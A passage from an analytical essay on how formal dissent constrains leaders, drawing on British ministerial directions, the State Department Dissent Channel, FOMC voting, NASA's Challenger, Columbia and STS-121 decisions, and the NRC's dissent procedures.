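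The Treasury has a stronger position than any accounting officer. Ministers can't collectively agree a policy that affects public spending unless Treasury ministers are content. If the Treasury and the department disagree beforehand, the paper that goes to ministers should state the Treasury's position in wording the Treasury accepts. In April 2026 the Treasury added guidance on which proposals count as "novel, contentious and repercussive", a category that needs its explicit consent. The list of changes on govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks revisions to government pages, does not mention the procedure for directions.

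### How often ministers sign directions

Directions are uncommon, though nobody outside government has a complete count. In February 1999 the prime minister, Tony Blair, told the Commons that the Treasury knew of 28 since 1981 (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 February 1999 vol 326 c231W*). Departments had to report only directions about propriety and regularity until December 1994, so the true number was probably higher. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) counted 62 between 1990 and 2015, of which 77 per cent concerned value for money.

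Since 2011 the government has been expected to publish ministerial directions by default, but its list, *Ministerial Directions*, has none from 2011 to 2014. The numbers rose later, and Civil Service World reported a jump in 2020 (*Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*). By April 2024 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, had counted 104 since 1990.

| Period | Directions | What the figure covers |
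|---|---|---|
| 1981 to February 1999 | 28 | Directions reported to the Treasury |
| 1990 to 2015 | 62 | Departments' data, analysed by the National Audit Office |
| 2011 to 2014 | 0 | Published directions |
| 2018 | 7 | Directions issued that year |
| 2019 | 5 | Directions issued that year |
| 2020 | 19 | Directions issued that year, mostly on support for businesses in the pandemic |
| 1990 to April 2024 | 104 | The Institute for Government's count |

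The public figures are a minimum. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the government replied that it does not publish this information (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

A direction also does not always mean that officials and ministers disagreed. Some of those in 2020 let departments exceed their spending limits in an emergency, which officials may have wanted as much as ministers did. The sums involved also vary widely. The Institute for Government reports that the Ministry of Defence once needed a direction to spend £500 on flights to Croatia for the father of a murdered serviceman, so that he could attend the trial, and that the Treasury needed one for the scheme that insured banks against losses in 2009.

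The largest projects rarely produce a direction. About half of the 62 directions involved less than £20 million, while the average project in the government's portfolio of major projects was worth £2.6 billion. Only two directions exceeded that average, and both came from the banking crisis.

### The Pergau dam

The best-known direction concerned £234 million of British aid for the Pergau hydroelectric dam in Malaysia. Officials at the Overseas Development Administration, which ran the aid programme, called it "a very bad buy", according to The Independent's *Major approved pounds 234m aid for 'wasteful' dam project*. Their permanent secretary, Sir Tim Lankester, advised against it. According to The Herald, he told MPs that Margaret Thatcher had first approved the project in 1988, when she was prime minister. The government had therefore backed the dam before he objected.

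The objection also reached the prime minister, John Major, who had succeeded Thatcher. In a minute of 16 February 1991, the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, recommended the aid to Major because of commitments already given. Hurd also drew Major's attention to Lankester's concerns in the minute, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 28 February 1994 vol 238 cc580-1W* (1994). Hurd signed the instruction on 4 July. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 28 October 1993 vol 230 cc731-2W* (1993), he later explained that Britain had given an undertaking at the highest level and made a formal offer, that the Malaysians wanted to proceed, and that withdrawing would have hurt British companies and exports.

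The ministers who overrode the objection understood it, but they gave more weight to Britain's promise and its trade than to the economics of the dam. Lankester later told the Public Accounts Committee that Major had taken the final decision, so Hurd's signature showed who was formally responsible but not necessarily who had decided.

Disclosure came too late to deter ministers, since the National Audit Office's *Pergau Hydro-Electric Project* (1993) appeared in October 1993, more than two years after the direction. Even then the government refused to publish the direction, calling it an internal document, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 31 January 1994 vol 236 c496W* (1994). The record nevertheless protected Lankester, and the Public Accounts Committee concluded that he had been right to require a direction, as The Independent reported.

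The World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged the aid in the High Court, which ruled it unlawful in November 1994. The law allowed the foreign secretary to pay for overseas development, and the judges held that a project as economically unsound as Pergau did not qualify. Lankester had asked for a direction because he thought the aid was not a prudent and economical use of the money. A minister told MPs that he had not objected on grounds of propriety (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 April 1994 vol 241 c701W*, 1994). His written objection therefore gave the campaigners strong evidence about the project's economics, but it did not warn Hurd that the payment might be illegal.

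The ruling constrained the government but did not stop the dam, because Britain kept its promise to Malaysia with money from outside the aid budget. Hurd admitted that four other aid projects would have to draw on reserves to be legally safe, according to The Independent. The month after the ruling, departments had to start telling the Treasury about value-for-money directions as well. The timing suggests that Pergau prompted this change.

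### Kids Company

Officials can be slow to use the procedure, as they were with Kids Company, a London charity for vulnerable young people. The charity received £42 million from seven departments over 15 years. Officials worried for more than a decade about its finances and whether other organisations would use the money better, yet no accounting officer asked for a direction until June 2015. The Cabinet Office's accounting officer then objected that a further £3 million grant was unlikely to be value for money. Ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed shortly afterwards.

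The National Audit Office found two earlier "near misses". In 2013 the accounting officer at the Department for Education commissioned a paper setting out the public interest in continuing to fund the charity. In April 2015 the Cabinet Office's accounting officer considered asking for a direction on a £4.3 million payment but decided he did not need one. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that accounting officers across government had failed to stand up to ministers.

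The charity's closure does not by itself prove the official right. In 2021 a High Court judge refused to ban its founder and trustees from running companies, and she thought its restructuring might have succeeded if unfounded allegations of sexual abuse had not become public the summer it closed. The grant may still have been a poor risk when ministers approved it.

Ministers clearly wanted to make the payment, and it went ahead despite the official's written objection. The earlier payments may be more informative, because officials had similar doubts about those but let them proceed without a direction. An accounting officer who has approved a series of grants also finds it harder to explain why the next one is different.

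### Plans dropped before a direction

The Pergau and Kids Company cases can't show how often the procedure works, because a minister issues a direction only to override an official's objection. If the minister gives way, there is no direction to sign or publish, so the list of directions leaves out every case in which the objection succeeded.

The number of directions the public sees does not show how often accounting officers' warnings change ministers' plans. Ten directions in a year could follow warnings about 100 proposals, 90 of which ministers dropped or changed, or warnings about only ten proposals, all of which ministers insisted on.

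People who know the system think ministers often give way, though none of the sources cited here gives a count. Durrant writes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn that a policy may be poor value or hard to carry out. *Why did HMRC's Jim Harra challenge the Chancellor's spending plans?*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW, mentions a rumour that officials draft many more letters than they send, because ministers change their minds after a discussion. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, described to Civil Service World a long and vigorous argument between ministers and officials before a direction.

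The National Audit Office accepted that the threat of a direction can prevent poor decisions, but found no way of knowing how systematically it does. The Treasury told the auditors that it kept no record of cases in which an accounting officer raised concerns but did not seek a direction. Blair had given much the same answer in 1999. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the existing records, because they omit the cases in which dissent would have constrained a minister.

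There is also evidence that officials don't use the threat enough. The auditors examined three failed or troubled projects for which nobody had sought a direction despite repeated warnings:

| Project | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Single Payment Scheme for farmers | Unforeseen extra costs of £680 million between 2005 and 2009 |
| FiReControl, which was to replace local fire control rooms with regional centres | Cancelled in 2010, with at least £469 million wasted |
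| National Programme for IT in the health service, an £11.4 billion programme | Years of delay, before the government broke it up in 2011 |

Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, also cited the purchase of two aircraft carriers that the defence budget could not afford. She thought the resulting delay had cost about £2 billion and that somebody should have stopped the contract. A direction might not have changed any of these decisions, but it would have forced a minister to take responsibility for them.

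Officials keep quiet partly because standing up to ministers has a reputation for damaging careers. The Institute for Government found that they were also reluctant to expose a disagreement with their own secretary of state. Francis Maude, then the minister for civil service reform, wanted officials to ask for written directions more freely and ministers to be more relaxed about signing them. An official who does not ask for one is implicitly assuring Parliament that the spending is sound, and may have to defend it to the Public Accounts Committee years later. That risk is less immediate than a quarrel with the minister, and successors share it.

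The Treasury could count the cases in which a minister changes or drops a plan after an accounting officer's warning. Accounting officers already discuss most requests for a ministerial direction with the Treasury before finalising them, so it could log each discussion, record whether the minister then changed the plan, and publish yearly totals without naming anyone. It requires departments to publish a summary of the accounting officer's assessment for each project in the major projects portfolio, but these summaries cover projects that go ahead and contain little about proposals that ministers abandoned after a warning.

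### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department opened its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, to let staff send objections past their own superiors. Under the long-standing rules in its Foreign Affairs Manual, American employees may use the channel to write about substantive foreign policy if they cannot get their views considered through ordinary channels, but not to complain about management or personnel. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state on strategy, acknowledges each message within two working days, passes it to the department's leaders, and must normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The manual makes retaliation a disciplinary offence.

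Under these rules, Ball's memorandum would not have waited four months, because the writer no longer depends on a sympathetic aide to deliver it. But the office that replies works for the secretary of state, whose policy the message usually criticises. The secretary can continue the policy without signing anything, and neither Congress nor the public automatically receives a copy of the message.

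One message has an unusually full public history because its sender, David Trask, was the department's chief historian. His office published the documentary series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. In the spring of 1980, officials decided to recheck almost two dozen compilations that they had already cleared or nearly cleared for release, because they feared that earlier reviewers had missed sensitive information from foreign governments. Trask argued against the decision for two months and warned that it would delay the series, but his superior declined to support him.

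On 11 June he sent a message through the Dissent Channel. According to the Office of the Historian's *No Policy Issue Can Be of Comparable Importance*, he asked for it to be kept from the officials he was criticising, but the Policy Planning Staff added them to the distribution before the end of the month. This gave them a chance to answer him, but it also meant that he could not object to the department's leaders without his opponents knowing. The second review continued in the meantime.

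In early October, Under Secretary David Newsom heard both sides on one of the compilations. He agreed with Trask that documents on NATO military planning could be released, subject to consultation with the National Security Council staff, but kept other papers secret. Anthony Lake, the director of policy planning, then answered the dissent message. He agreed that the series was central to open government but called the second review "proper". The department's historians describe his reply as a total rejection.

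Trask was right about the delays. His opponents had expected to print nine volumes between September and December 1980, but none appeared that year. Eight came out between 1981 and 1984, and the department published the last in two parts, in 1987 and 1989. Newsom's concession came from a separate appeal over particular deletions, so the dissent message may have contributed nothing to it.

The rule against reprisals has not always protected dissenters. In April 1971, twenty American officials in Dhaka signed a telegram condemning their government's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed it. President Nixon continued to support Pakistan, and the administration removed Blood from his post.

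The State Department has tried to keep Dissent Channel messages confidential to protect candour. In July 2021, 23 members of the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. When a House committee later demanded the cable, Secretary of State Antony Blinken at first refused, saying disclosure would discourage future dissenters. In 2023, under threat of a contempt vote, the department let committee members read it. Blinken's worry is reasonable, given how students behaved in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment when an observer could read their chats. But confidentiality also removes most of the political pressure that would make an unpersuaded secretary of state change a policy.

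### Minuted objections in Norway and Finland

Some constitutions require ministers to object to decisions they think are unlawful. In Norway, the king and his ministers take formal decisions in the Council of State. Article 30 of the constitution requires a member who thinks a decision breaks the constitution or the law to protest strongly and have the protest entered in the record. The constitution treats a member who fails to do this as having agreed, and parliament can impeach that member.

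Parliament enforced the principle in 1836, when it impeached Severin Løvenskiold, the Norwegian prime minister at the court in Stockholm, for failing to protest King Charles John's decision to dissolve it. The court of impeachment fined him. A few years later the king made him governor-general of Norway, so pleasing the king helped his career despite the fine.

Under Finland's constitution, every minister who takes part in a government decision is responsible for it unless the minister has objected and had the objection entered in the minutes. This applies even to decisions that the minister thinks are legal. An independent lawyer, the chancellor of justice, also attends government meetings and reviews the legality of the government's decisions. If ministers ignore the chancellor's comment, the chancellor must have it entered in the minutes and may take further steps.

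Such rules give ministers a reason to object even when they expect to lose. In the earlier illustration, an adviser objected if a·v, the expected value of changing the decision, exceeded c, the cost of objecting. Let f be the chance that parliament or a court later punishes those who agreed, and m the loss from that punishment. The condition becomes

a·v + f·m > c

If the objection has no chance of success, a·v is zero. With invented figures of 0.1 for f, 50 for m and 3 for c, the left-hand side is 5, which is greater than c, so the minister still objects. The rule has led to a dissent without making the leader more likely to listen.

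The rule protects the objecting minister more reliably than it restrains the leader. An objection changes the leader's calculation only if it is persuasive or creates a risk the leader would not otherwise face, and a confidential minute may do neither. The minute can even ease the pressure on a determined leader, because a minister who has escaped liability has less reason to resign or keep opposing the decision.

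Recorded dissent could restrain a leader who needs the ministers' cooperation. If five ministers insist on recording in the minutes that a plan is illegal, the leader learns that they expect trouble and want no part of it, which may be more alarming than anything they say in the debate. In Finland a minister also has a vote, so enough objectors can defeat a proposal. Fear of punishment is probably weak in Norway, though, because its impeachment court has not tried anyone since it acquitted the former prime minister Abraham Berge and his colleagues in 1927.

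In Britain, the accounting officer of a public body with an independent board normally sits on that board. Treasury rules require the officer to vote against any proposal that conflicts with the officer's legal responsibilities, and abstaining is not sufficient.

### Votes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, keeps some of the best records of disagreement of any government body. Seven of its twelve votes belong to the governors of the Federal Reserve and one to the president of the New York Reserve Bank. The presidents of the other regional banks rotate through the remaining four, but all of them attend and speak even when they have no vote. The committee names its dissenters as soon as the meeting ends, explains their reasons in minutes three weeks later, and publishes a full transcript after about five years.

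Under Alan Greenspan, members of the US Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) disagreed with the chair much more often than they voted against him. In *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), the economist Ellen Meade used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to compare the two. Members disagreed during the discussion about 30 per cent of the time, but the rate of formal dissent was 7.5 per cent.

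Dissent became more frequent in 2025. Two governors voted against the chairman, Jerome Powell, in July, and one did in September. Two members dissented in October and three in December, and in both months some dissenters wanted a larger rate cut while others wanted none. Powell still won every vote, and no chair lost a committee vote on interest rates from 1987, when Greenspan took over, to the end of 2025.

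Despite this record, dissent may make the chair retreat before the vote, because a chair who hears the members' views first can propose a rate that most of them will accept. But members also give way to the chair. In February 1994, several wanted to raise rates by half a percentage point, while Greenspan wanted a quarter. He pressed them for a unanimous vote and got one, so the published vote does not show their disagreement.

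A majority can change policy against its chair's wishes. On 24 February 1986, four members of the Board of Governors, a separate body made up of the seven governors, outvoted its chair, Paul Volcker, to cut the rate at which the Federal Reserve lends to banks. He threatened to resign, and within hours the board postponed the cut so that he could seek matching cuts from Germany and Japan. The board went ahead less than two weeks later, so Volcker's prestige had delayed the cut but not prevented it.

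### What changed when the transcripts became public

Federal Reserve staff had taped committee meetings for years to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts. Most members did not know this until the autumn of 1993, when Greenspan disclosed it under pressure from Henry González, the chairman of the House Banking Committee. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish the transcripts, old and new, after a delay. This let researchers compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published. Few closed bodies allow this comparison, because they usually keep no verbatim record of meetings they expect to remain private.

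Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, coded whether members voiced agreement or disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposals in meetings before and after the change. Members became less willing to disagree aloud once they knew the public would read their words, as the reputation models predict for people who worry about looking badly informed. However, Greenspan's standing also rose in the 1990s and the economy became calmer, and either could have reduced disagreement without any change in publicity.

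Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to get round this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. They reasoned that new members had more to gain from impressing outsiders than members with established reputations, so publicity should change the newcomers' behaviour more. Their estimate of its effect has the form

effect = (newcomers after − newcomers before) − (veterans after − veterans before)

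If a calmer economy affected both groups equally, the subtraction removes its influence. To measure behaviour, the study used software to sort the language of the transcripts from Greenspan's 149 meetings into 40 topics, and also counted features such as questions and references to numbers.

They found that publicity seemed to improve less experienced members' prepared remarks but weaken their arguments with the chairman. In the discussion of the economy, which comes first, these members covered more topics and used more figures, as if they had prepared harder. In the later discussion of policy, they took less part in the debate and stayed closer to the subjects Greenspan raised.

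To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how strongly one member's choice of topics predicted what others talked about afterwards. By this measure, the newcomers became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss of open debate. But a member could get everyone talking about the housing market without changing the chairman's proposal on interest rates, so the study leaves open whether publication made the chair more or less constrained.

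The answer may also differ for an advisory body. If all twelve members vote, six opponents can block the chair's proposal even if they say little in the debate. A president's or minister's advisers have no such vote, so a rule that makes them more guarded takes away part of the little power they have. The British procedure reduces this risk by publishing only the final objection and the minister's order. The accounting officer and the minister can argue in private first, and the minister can back down without anyone outside knowing they disagreed.

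## Dissent in space and nuclear safety reviews

Unlike a presidential adviser, who usually has no vote, an engineer in a safety review may be able to hold up a project by refusing to sign. Managers then have a reason to get the engineer to agree before anyone senior hears of the refusal.

### The Challenger teleconference

Approval for a space shuttle flight passed up through four levels. Contractors certified their equipment in writing to project managers at NASA's centres. The project managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, who reported to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket boosters, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, where he reported to Stanley Reinartz.

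On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past a seal. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

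Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows that the engineers' evidence had gaps. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger. When someone on the line pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C), Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

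At that point, Thiokol could still stop the flight. Its managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves, and Kilminster rejoined the call to recommend launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it.

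The Principals Committee's rule of required agreement creates a similar pressure to settle. At Thiokol, the pressure worked partly by reversing the burden of proof. Lund testified that NASA had always made the company show that it was ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not.

Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Reinartz testified that he had decided not to pass it up. Around 11.30 that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area. Mulloy did not mention the argument about the O-rings because he considered it resolved and a matter for his own level. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard the next morning that some people at Thiokol had at first advised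 against launching below 53°F. But he was outside the launch chain, and his subordinates showed him Kilminster's fax. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, but any official has a reason to claim this after a disaster. Hardy's remark is better evidence because both Boisjoly and Mulloy remembered him making it before the launch. It suggests that NASA would have delayed the flight if Thiokol had stood by its objection. The case provides little evidence of how leaders treat dissent that reaches them, because no objection reached Moore.

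An earlier written safeguard had failed in much the same way. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage. Mulloy could waive it without telling anyone above him, and he did so for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers.

### Columbia and the requests for pictures

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds into Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long came off the external fuel tank. It struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2013). Engineers spotted the strike on film the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. The film could not show whether the wing had a hole, so several engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

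Wald and Schwartz (2003) reported in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that three such requests never reached the chair of the mission management team, which ran the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave a somewhat different account in its final report later that month. The chair, Linda Ham, had learned that somebody was asking for pictures. She tried to find out who needed them, but nobody would claim a formal requirement, and she had the request stopped.

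The engineers studying the strike had sent their request for pictures through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, which made it easy to miss. They took the refusal to mean that they had to show a mandatory need for the pictures, which they could not do without having them. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same kind of demand. Rodney Rocha, one of the Columbia engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it to the managers.

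The board identified eight missed opportunities during the flight, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. In one, the shuttle manager Wayne Hale telephoned a defence official to start the process of getting pictures, but Ham's order then ended the effort. In another, a colleague discussed the request with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and no action followed. Hale and O'Connor played larger roles in a dispute over foam three years later.

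Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. Delaying Challenger's launch would have avoided the cold that night, but a damaged Columbia would have needed an improvised repair or rescue. A formal objection might have constrained Ham by persuading her to reverse her decision not to look at the wing, but it might not have saved the crew.

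### NASA's formal dissent process

After Columbia, NASA gave separate **technical authorities** responsibility for engineering, safety and health, so that specialists in those fields would not depend on the project manager for approval. They also guide staff through what the agency calls formal dissent. NASA (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's best interests and important enough for higher managers to review promptly. Until 2020 the agency's term was "dissenting opinion". NASA's documents describe these steps:

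1. The objector tells the decision-maker that the disagreement is a formal one and explains its basis. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) notes that the objector must believe a change would be "for the good of NASA", which covers safety, the mission and the project.
2. When appropriate, the two sides put the dispute in a memorandum. A representative of each view approves it, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*.
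3. The two sides present their views together to the next level of management. Word of the dispute goes at least two levels above the original decision, according to NASA training slides.
4. The manager decides. The objector receives the decision in writing, and it becomes part of the project's record, as NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains.
5. An objector who is dissatisfied with the process or the outcome can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the NASA administrator.

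The joint memorandum addresses a weakness that the Challenger inquiry exposed. Lucas heard about Thiokol's objection from the men who had argued against it, and they told him it was no longer an issue. If Boisjoly or Lund had approved the wording of what he was told, Lucas would have learned that engineers still opposed the launch. Notifying managers two levels up would also have taken the dispute past Reinartz to Aldrich and Moore.

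But the process starts only if somebody invokes it. When Reinartz asked for disagreement at the end of the teleconference, Thiokol's engineers let their managers speak for them, and Boisjoly later testified that he respected management's right to decide. A rule that sent a dispute to higher officials whenever a contractor reversed its advice would not have required him to defy his employer. The process would also have had little time to work, because the launch was then scheduled for less than eleven hours after the call ended.

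The record also stays inside the agency unless NASA or the objector releases it, whereas a British written direction goes to Parliament's auditors. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees called their open letter against White House changes to the agency a "formal dissent", Flying reported. They were publicly contesting national policy, not asking the next manager up to review a technical decision.

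### The "no-go" votes on STS-121

The July 2006 flight of the shuttle Discovery (STS-121) is the clearest case of senior safety officials giving the leader a written refusal. The dispute was about ice-frost ramps, the foam coverings over 37 metal fittings on the fuel tank. NASA had removed other foam from the tank after a large piece broke off during the previous flight. It had also tried a new ramp design, but it shed a large chunk in a wind tunnel. Managers chose to fly with the old ramps for a few missions while engineers worked on a better version.

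The largest piece of ramp foam known to have come off in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds (40 grams), according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006). Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and one that size might destroy the shuttle if it came off at the worst time and place. Engineers therefore rated the risk "probable/catastrophic". NASA had never flown a shuttle with a system it had formally placed in that category.

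The flight readiness review ended on 17 June, after two days of argument in a room that held about 250 people. O'Connor, still the head of safety, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no-go". Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that each man crossed out the sentence on the flight certificate saying he concurred with the mission and replaced it with his own words. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle." Both added that they would not appeal.

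They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the flight. They did not think the crew was in serious danger, since astronauts on a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station and wait for rescue. Two days later, they said in a joint statement that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open" (NASA, 2006). O'Connor thought the danger was only slightly above what was acceptable, and he voted no partly to make sure the highest possible authority made the decision. Because the administrator, Michael Griffin, was sitting in the review, the objection had already reached the last level of appeal.

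Griffin set the launch for 1 July. At NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), he gave several reasons:

- Shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps, and the ramps had caused neither of the two losses.
- The models predicted more damage than the flights had shown, so he thought they were too pessimistic.
- A change made in haste could be worse than the existing design, and engineers needed data from another flight to understand why the foam came off.
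- President Bush's budget would end the shuttle in 2010. Waiting now might force NASA to crowd its remaining station flights into the last year.

The last argument used one of the Columbia board's criticisms as a reason to fly. CAIB had found that NASA's managers were trying to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet a space station deadline, and that the evidence supported the employees who felt under pressure. Griffin wanted to avoid another such rush. But with a fixed retirement date, every delay strengthens the case for flying, regardless of the hardware's condition.

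The decision depended on the crew being able to inspect the shuttle in orbit, attempt repairs and, if necessary, wait on the station for rescue. The station could support the extra astronauts for about 82 days, and NASA was preparing the shuttle Atlantis to launch a rescue in roughly half that time. Griffin admitted that he would have had to "think harder" about putting a crew aboard without those options. In the earlier inequality, the rescue plan reduced the loss if foam struck the shuttle, so he could accept a chance of damage that his two officials would not. However, Atlantis would have flown with the same kind of ramps, and O'Connor agreed that approving the rescue launch would have been a tough call.

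By the four-part test, this was an override. Griffin wanted to launch, his officials wanted the ramps redesigned first, and the launch date did not change. The vote did not produce the rescue plan or the redesign, since both were already under way. O'Connor and Scolese had also opposed shipping the tank to Florida with the old ramps, Spaceflight Now reported. That earlier opposition may have encouraged the redesign, but a failed wind-tunnel test and a year of worry about foam would also explain it.

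Publicity did not stop Griffin either. Reporters questioned him about the dissent within hours, two weeks before the launch date, and he answered that advisers advise and the administrator decides. John Shannon, a shuttle manager, thought the press had mischaracterised the objections a little. He told Spaceflight Now that O'Connor and Scolese would have changed the ramps if asked only about their own fields, but that almost everyone accepted the wider reasons for flying. O'Connor ended his note by concurring with the mission, which supports Shannon's account, but Scolese wrote only that he would not appeal.

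Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on the 17th. The table shows how little the landing proves. It assumes that "probable" means an even chance of losing a shuttle to ramp foam over the period the rating covered, and that every flight carries the same independent risk. Harwood gave that period as about 100 flights in one article and as the 17 flights remaining in the programme in another, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (2006).

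| An even chance of one loss over | Risk per flight | Chance of no such loss in 114 flights | Chance that STS-121 is safe from this hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flights | 0.7% | 45% | 99.3% |
| 17 flights | 4.0% | 1% | 96.0% |

Griffin's appeal to history is a strong argument against the second reading, under which 114 flights without such a loss would have been very lucky, but a weak one against the first. Discovery's safe landing barely helps in choosing between the two readings, because it was likely under both. The objectors had not predicted an accident and had said they expected the crew to come home.

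The flight record may also be a poor guide to a tank with a new shape. Discovery was the first shuttle to fly without the foam that NASA had removed, though engineers had tested the airflow and expected no unusual stress on the ramps. Safe flights had misled managers before Columbia's last mission. Foam came off the tank two missions earlier, and at the next readiness review managers accepted with little question that it was safe to fly, according to CAIB.

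The people at the briefing agreed that the review was better than earlier ones. Hale, by then the shuttle programme manager, said that in the past people would have kept quiet and complained in the corridor afterwards, though he could recall at least one earlier "no-go" recommendation, from a subsystem manager. These managers were praising their own agency, but the certificate supports them on one point, because the objectors chose their own words and the leader read them before the launch.

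### Two routes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can use **non-concurrence** to disagree with a document before the agency issues it (NRC, 2020) and a **differing professional opinion** to disagree with a position it already holds (NRC, 2023). The agency expects staff to try informal discussion first, and predicted in 2015 guidance that this would resolve most issues.

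| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A draft that the employee has helped to prepare or review | An established agency position or decision |
| Who responds | The employee's supervisor and the official responsible for the document | A panel reviews the case, then a senior manager decides |
| If the employee still disagrees | The employee can file a differing professional opinion | The employee can appeal, usually to the head of the agency's staff |
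| Publication | Possible if the employee asks and the document is public | A summary, and possibly the case file if the employee asks |

A decision is easier to change at the non-concurrence stage, because the official has not yet signed anything and can alter the text without a public retreat. A differing professional opinion gets a more independent hearing, since the employee can propose names for one of the panel's seats, but by then the agency has a position to defend. The 2023 revision changed the target times for handling cases, added a "rapid resolution process" and let deputy office directors and deputy regional administrators make the decision. Quicker answers help a dissenter whose objection concerns a running reactor, though a deputy may be less willing than the head of an office to reverse the office's position.

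Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both routes. In his 2013 differing professional opinion, he argued that the reactors should stop until their owner had shown that key equipment could withstand newly estimated shaking from nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, the head of the agency's staff rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept operating. Peck did get a reasoned reply from people outside his chain of command, which George Ball did not get for his first memorandum.

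Other evidence on results is limited. In *Stifling Dissent*, the watchdog group POGO (2020) compared dissent channels across the federal government and found few public cases in which one had led to change or serious reconsideration. It distinguished channels that only report dissent to leaders from those that try to resolve it, which are mostly in technical agencies like the NRC. Public cases probably understate the effect of non-concurrence, because outsiders are unlikely to notice when an official corrects a draft. None of the sources cited here gives the number of filings that changed the NRC's position, so they do not establish a success rate.

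The NRC's own reviews show concern about how it treats dissenters. After an audit by its inspector general in September 2000, the head of its staff issued interim guidance and asked a panel to examine the cases filed since 1994. According to NRC, the panel was also to look for employees whose dissent had contributed significantly to the agency or to public safety but had not been adequately recognized. NRC (2014) prohibited harassment, retaliation and discrimination against anyone who took part in a non-concurrence, and promised recognition for those who improved a decision. Measuring how many employees fear reprisal despite this prohibition would require a survey that includes people who had doubts but never filed.

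The US Energy Department has used a stricter rule for the groups that review the safety of work on nuclear explosives. Under DOE (2004), a member who disagreed with the consensus could submit a minority opinion. The group had to include it in full in its memorandum, and the majority had to answer it in writing. The official who received the memorandum therefore read both the objector's own argument and the reply, without the objector having to appeal.

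### Pressure on the regulator in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to meet tighter deadlines, with 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 to decide on licence renewals. In February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganisation that joins licensing and inspection teams under a "single point of accountability", according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Coordination may improve, but an inspector who objects to a licensing decision may now share a manager with the people who made it.

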